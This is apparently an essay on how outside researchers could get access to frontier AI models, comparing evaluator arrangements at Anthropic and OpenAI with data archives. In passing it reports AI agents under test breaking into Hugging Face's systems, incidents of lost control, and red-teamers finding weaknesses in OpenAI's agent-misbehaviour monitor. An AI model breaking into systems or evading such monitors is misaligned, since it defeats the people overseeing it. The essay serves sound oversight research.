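| Grey-box | Also train the model further on her own examples (fine-tuning), see how probable it considered each word, and observe some of its internal states | She works out the model's size and design from the probabilities |
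| White-box | Also view and change all the internal states, and set her own goal for the further training | She reconstructs parts of the model, perhaps even its weights |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. None of the three depths requires the developer to hand over a copy. The developer can let researchers work through an interface to its own servers or invite them to its offices.

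Deeper access helps because no one can try every possible query. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model would give a dangerous answer. With black-box access, she has to query it many times and count the dangerous answers, and she may miss rare ones. With grey-box access, she can read the probabilities directly, and she can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its safety training had hidden. White-box access lets her look inside the model for signs that it is lying or deliberately doing badly on a test.

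She also needs information and time. A developer might tell her only which topics it left out of the training data, or give her full reports of its own tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, a researcher with three days of white-box access may not have time to build tests that use it.

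Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. The lowest, AL1, pairs black-box access with minimal information, which they think is the minimum the EU code requires. AL2 adds grey-box access and more information, which they consider clearly feasible for developers. AL3 adds white-box access, which they believed no outside evaluator had yet tried on a model with private weights. They had to rely on public accounts of what companies provide, and they concede that the code is open to interpretation.

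The levels are also meant only for testing for dangerous abilities. The psychologist studying flattery may need only black-box access, as long as the model doesn't change halfway through her experiment. Even the deepest access doesn't make results reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the settings tested.

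### What the embedded evaluators received

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Later that month, six companies at the White House signed a voluntary accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

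Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that METR had begun work there. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, including METR.

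The Anthropic terms below come from Reuters. The OpenAI terms come mainly from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | Task | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions |
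| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review a chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected models and records, for four months | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | That run only | Not given |
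| Transluce at OpenAI | Check the quality of OpenAI's own tests | Selected models and documents, for six weeks | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models in training | Not given | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire may be the first outsider to make serious use of something like white-box access at OpenAI, but the announcements are too vague to be sure.

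OpenAI has not yet provided what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

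Anthropic has come much closer to meeting its pledge, though so far with one team. Its arrangement resembles the US Census Bureau's practice of giving outsiders the duties of staff. But anyone who meets the Bureau's conditions can apply to use its data, while METR's people are embedded at Anthropic to carry out METR's own assessment. Neither company's programme arranges access for other people, as a broker would.

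### The developer keeps the only copy

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, with good reason, because a stolen copy would work as well for the thief as for them. UK Biobank could ask researchers to delete the data they had downloaded, but a developer whose weights had leaked would have to ask strangers to delete them, while competitors studied a model that had been very expensive to make.

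Some developers publish the weights of certain models. An archive could keep these weights as it keeps a public-use file, and researchers could examine them in as much detail as they like without asking permission. Most research with white-box methods has used such models, but researchers can't determine from this work what a developer's unpublished model would do.

The broker can't promise that a model will still be available next year, or easily prove that the researcher is testing the right one. ICPSR's staff can compare a released file with the preserved original, but a broker must rely on the developer's assurance that the model answering the queries is the one the public uses. Beers and Toner mention this risk and suggest that future tools could stop an owner from replacing an audited model with another.

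### Every use costs money

Unlike a public-use file, a model costs money each time someone uses it, because it has to compute every answer. Difficult work can need a great deal of computing. In 2026, the research organization Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems, a set of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the runs cost more than $220,000. That would pay for about 37 average annual ICPSR memberships, and all the dues ICPSR forecast for fiscal 2026 would cover only 22 such projects.

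This example is expensive, whereas the psychologist's experiment might cost less than her conference travel. That range makes it hard for a broker to budget. ICPSR can estimate the cost of supporting another user of its secure environment, but a broker that promised to pay for computing could spend its annual budget on one ambitious team. It would have to ration use by judging which projects deserved the money, which ICPSR mostly avoids when it approves applications for data.

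The developer could supply the computing for free. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units in which developers measure use). Keeping payment out of the relationship has some value, but the developer still controls how much work the evaluator can do.

### Models change faster than committees decide

Epoch also combines results from many tests into an index of AI capability. The top model has kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. A researcher who needs one agency's data at a US research data center may wait about five months from proposal to first login. If she were applying to study the leading model, the lead would have changed about three times before she could start, or four or five times if several agencies were involved.

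People may go on using a model for months after another one beats it, and its faults still matter to them. But a study meant to inform a release decision has to finish before the release. The EU code's 20 business days alone would take up more than half of a seven-week lead, and Lavinda's 18 days of silence would take up more than a third.

Third-party review doesn't have to take five months, since ICPSR usually decides on restricted data in two to four weeks. A broker could also approve a researcher and her project once, then let her use successive models without applying again. This would be harder when a new model could do something dangerous that the old one couldn't, because the broker wouldn't have considered that risk when approving the project.

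Speed also makes old results harder to check. If an archive has kept the 1962 file, another scientist can rerun an analysis of it exactly. To repeat an experiment on a model, she needs the same version, which the developer may have stopped running. Charnock and colleagues note that even during a 20-day evaluation, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer describe the released version. A broker could ask developers to keep certain versions available, but someone would have to pay for the computers to run them.

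### The danger is in what a user can do

When ICPSR checks a table, it looks for cells that might reveal someone's identity. A model's instructions for making a pathogen have no comparable cell, so a checker would need to know enough biology to recognize what was dangerous. The researcher would also have read the output before the checker saw it.

Controls therefore have to apply earlier, to who gets access and which version of the model they can use. The riskiest version for a broker to handle is one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Evaluators need this version because refusals can hide what the model is able to do, but an attacker would want it too. Two of the leaks from UK Biobank's platform apparently involved borrowed logins. A borrowed login to this version of a model would give the borrower a working tool, not just a file to sell.

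Anthropic already takes account of this in one of its programmes. According to Lavinda's records, Anthropic's verification of a life science organization normally lasts a year, but only about six months for high-risk access. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, records of everything a user does, background checks, and rooms where evaluators read sensitive documents on site. Anyone who has worked in a research data center would recognize most of these, though the paper draws its examples from audits and inspections in other industries.

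Privacy still matters for some research on AI. A study of what people tell chatbots would need records of real conversations, which can identify the speaker as easily as a medical file can. Anthropic does not share customer data even with METR. Archives' methods for restricted data suit this kind of research well.

### Findings can hurt the supplier

An AI company might lose customers, investors or a court case over a bad result, whereas a tobacco regulator doesn't lose customers when a researcher finds that teenagers are smoking more. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A published finding about another such incident could become evidence.

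Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Both companies had real concerns about trade secrets. A detail about how a company trained its model can be valuable to a rival and also explain why the model is dangerous. A company's motives are probably best judged by what it lets evaluators say about its redactions. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they cover, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions.

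Employees are a harder source to protect. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

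A broker would feel the same pressure in a less obvious form. After a year of unwelcome papers, the developer could be slow to renew its agreement without ever objecting to a particular project. The broker's staff would notice which kinds of project had caused the delay.

### A handful of suppliers

ICPSR had more than 160 sponsored projects when it lost several federal grants in 2025. The White House accord has six signatories, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. If one leading developer left a broker, researchers could lose access to the model they most wanted to study, and no other supplier could provide it.

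AI developers also compete with each other. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR partly because evaluators may work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who are working with Anthropic on other projects. A broker that served every developer would need similar limits on what its own staff could share with each other if it saw confidential material. It could avoid some of this by handling only applications, as the US statistical agencies' shared website does, and leaving confidential material with the developers.

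One advantage of having few suppliers is that a broker could bring them all together to agree on common terms, which no archive could do with thousands of depositors. At present, terms vary even within one company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for giving each assessor different amounts of time and access. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, so it is hardly neutral, but the announcements confirm that the time and access differed.

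### Who should arrange access?

The argument for an independent broker starts with how OpenAI and Anthropic choose reviewers: they pick their own. Mother Jones argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the investigators examine. If a broker selected researchers by published criteria, the company would have one less way to steer the results. The broker would also make reviewers financially independent of the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two firms run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

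Someone would still have to pay the broker. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money is the problem "as always" and that evaluators need a viable business model. The critics also want reviewers to have much deeper access than a broker could demand by itself. Letting a neutral committee choose any reviewers it likes would not address this main complaint if those reviewers still got only a narrow view of the model.

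Developers can argue that direct arrangements allow more openness. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything because some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, but it can show the material to a few trusted people and have them report their conclusions. Anthropic compares these people to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner.

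Direct access has nevertheless produced criticism as well as praise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argued that outside assessments guard against blind spots, and this proved true of OpenAI's own monitoring. In 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors agents inside OpenAI for misbehavior, and METR reported that they found several new weaknesses. An independent committee could hardly have arranged this test without the company's help. But companies can also limit such help. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside investigators had six days on site in total and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it.

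Supporters of privacy-preserving tools think the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny is partly technical. Beers and Toner describe software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, that works much like the remote job servers some statistical offices use. The researcher proposes a question, the owner approves it, and the software returns only the answer. In a trial with the video platform Dailymotion, researchers wrote their code using mock data, and the company then ran it on the real records. They found that the platform's recommendations didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. OpenMined also supports joint analyses by the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy.

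A second trial involved Anthropic and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The institute wanted to test a model with biology questions that Anthropic couldn't see, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights from the institute. OpenMined put the questions and the weights into a secure enclave, which here means a sealed-off part of a computer, not a secure environment like ICPSR's. The enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The evaluation took under two hours.

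This would be an attractive way for an archive to let outsiders query data that neither they nor the archive's staff could see. But the trial used GPT-2, an old model whose weights are public, and a public set of questions. Beers and Toner believe the basic research problems are solved but that much engineering remains before the method works for the largest models. Charnock and colleagues, who are a little more cautious, think such tools must become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate, and note that everyone involved in an enclave still has to be online at the same time.

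In both trials the owner could also refuse any question. Software can remove a company's reason for refusing, but the company can still refuse, so Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop. Europe's code of practice goes part of the way by committing the developers that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access. That word is open to dispute, and Charnock and colleagues developed a taxonomy to suggest what it might mean. The code also concerns evaluators of serious risks, so it does little for the psychologist. The first requests under Europe's platform law were slow, which suggests that a right to access can take a long time to produce any data.

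The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that Beers and Toner offer as an example, comes closest to combining a broker with a legal duty. The National Science Foundation would vet research projects, and companies would have to give approved researchers internal information. The companies couldn't replace the vetting body the way Meta replaced ICPSR. However, the bill covers social media platforms, so a similar arrangement for frontier models would need its own law.
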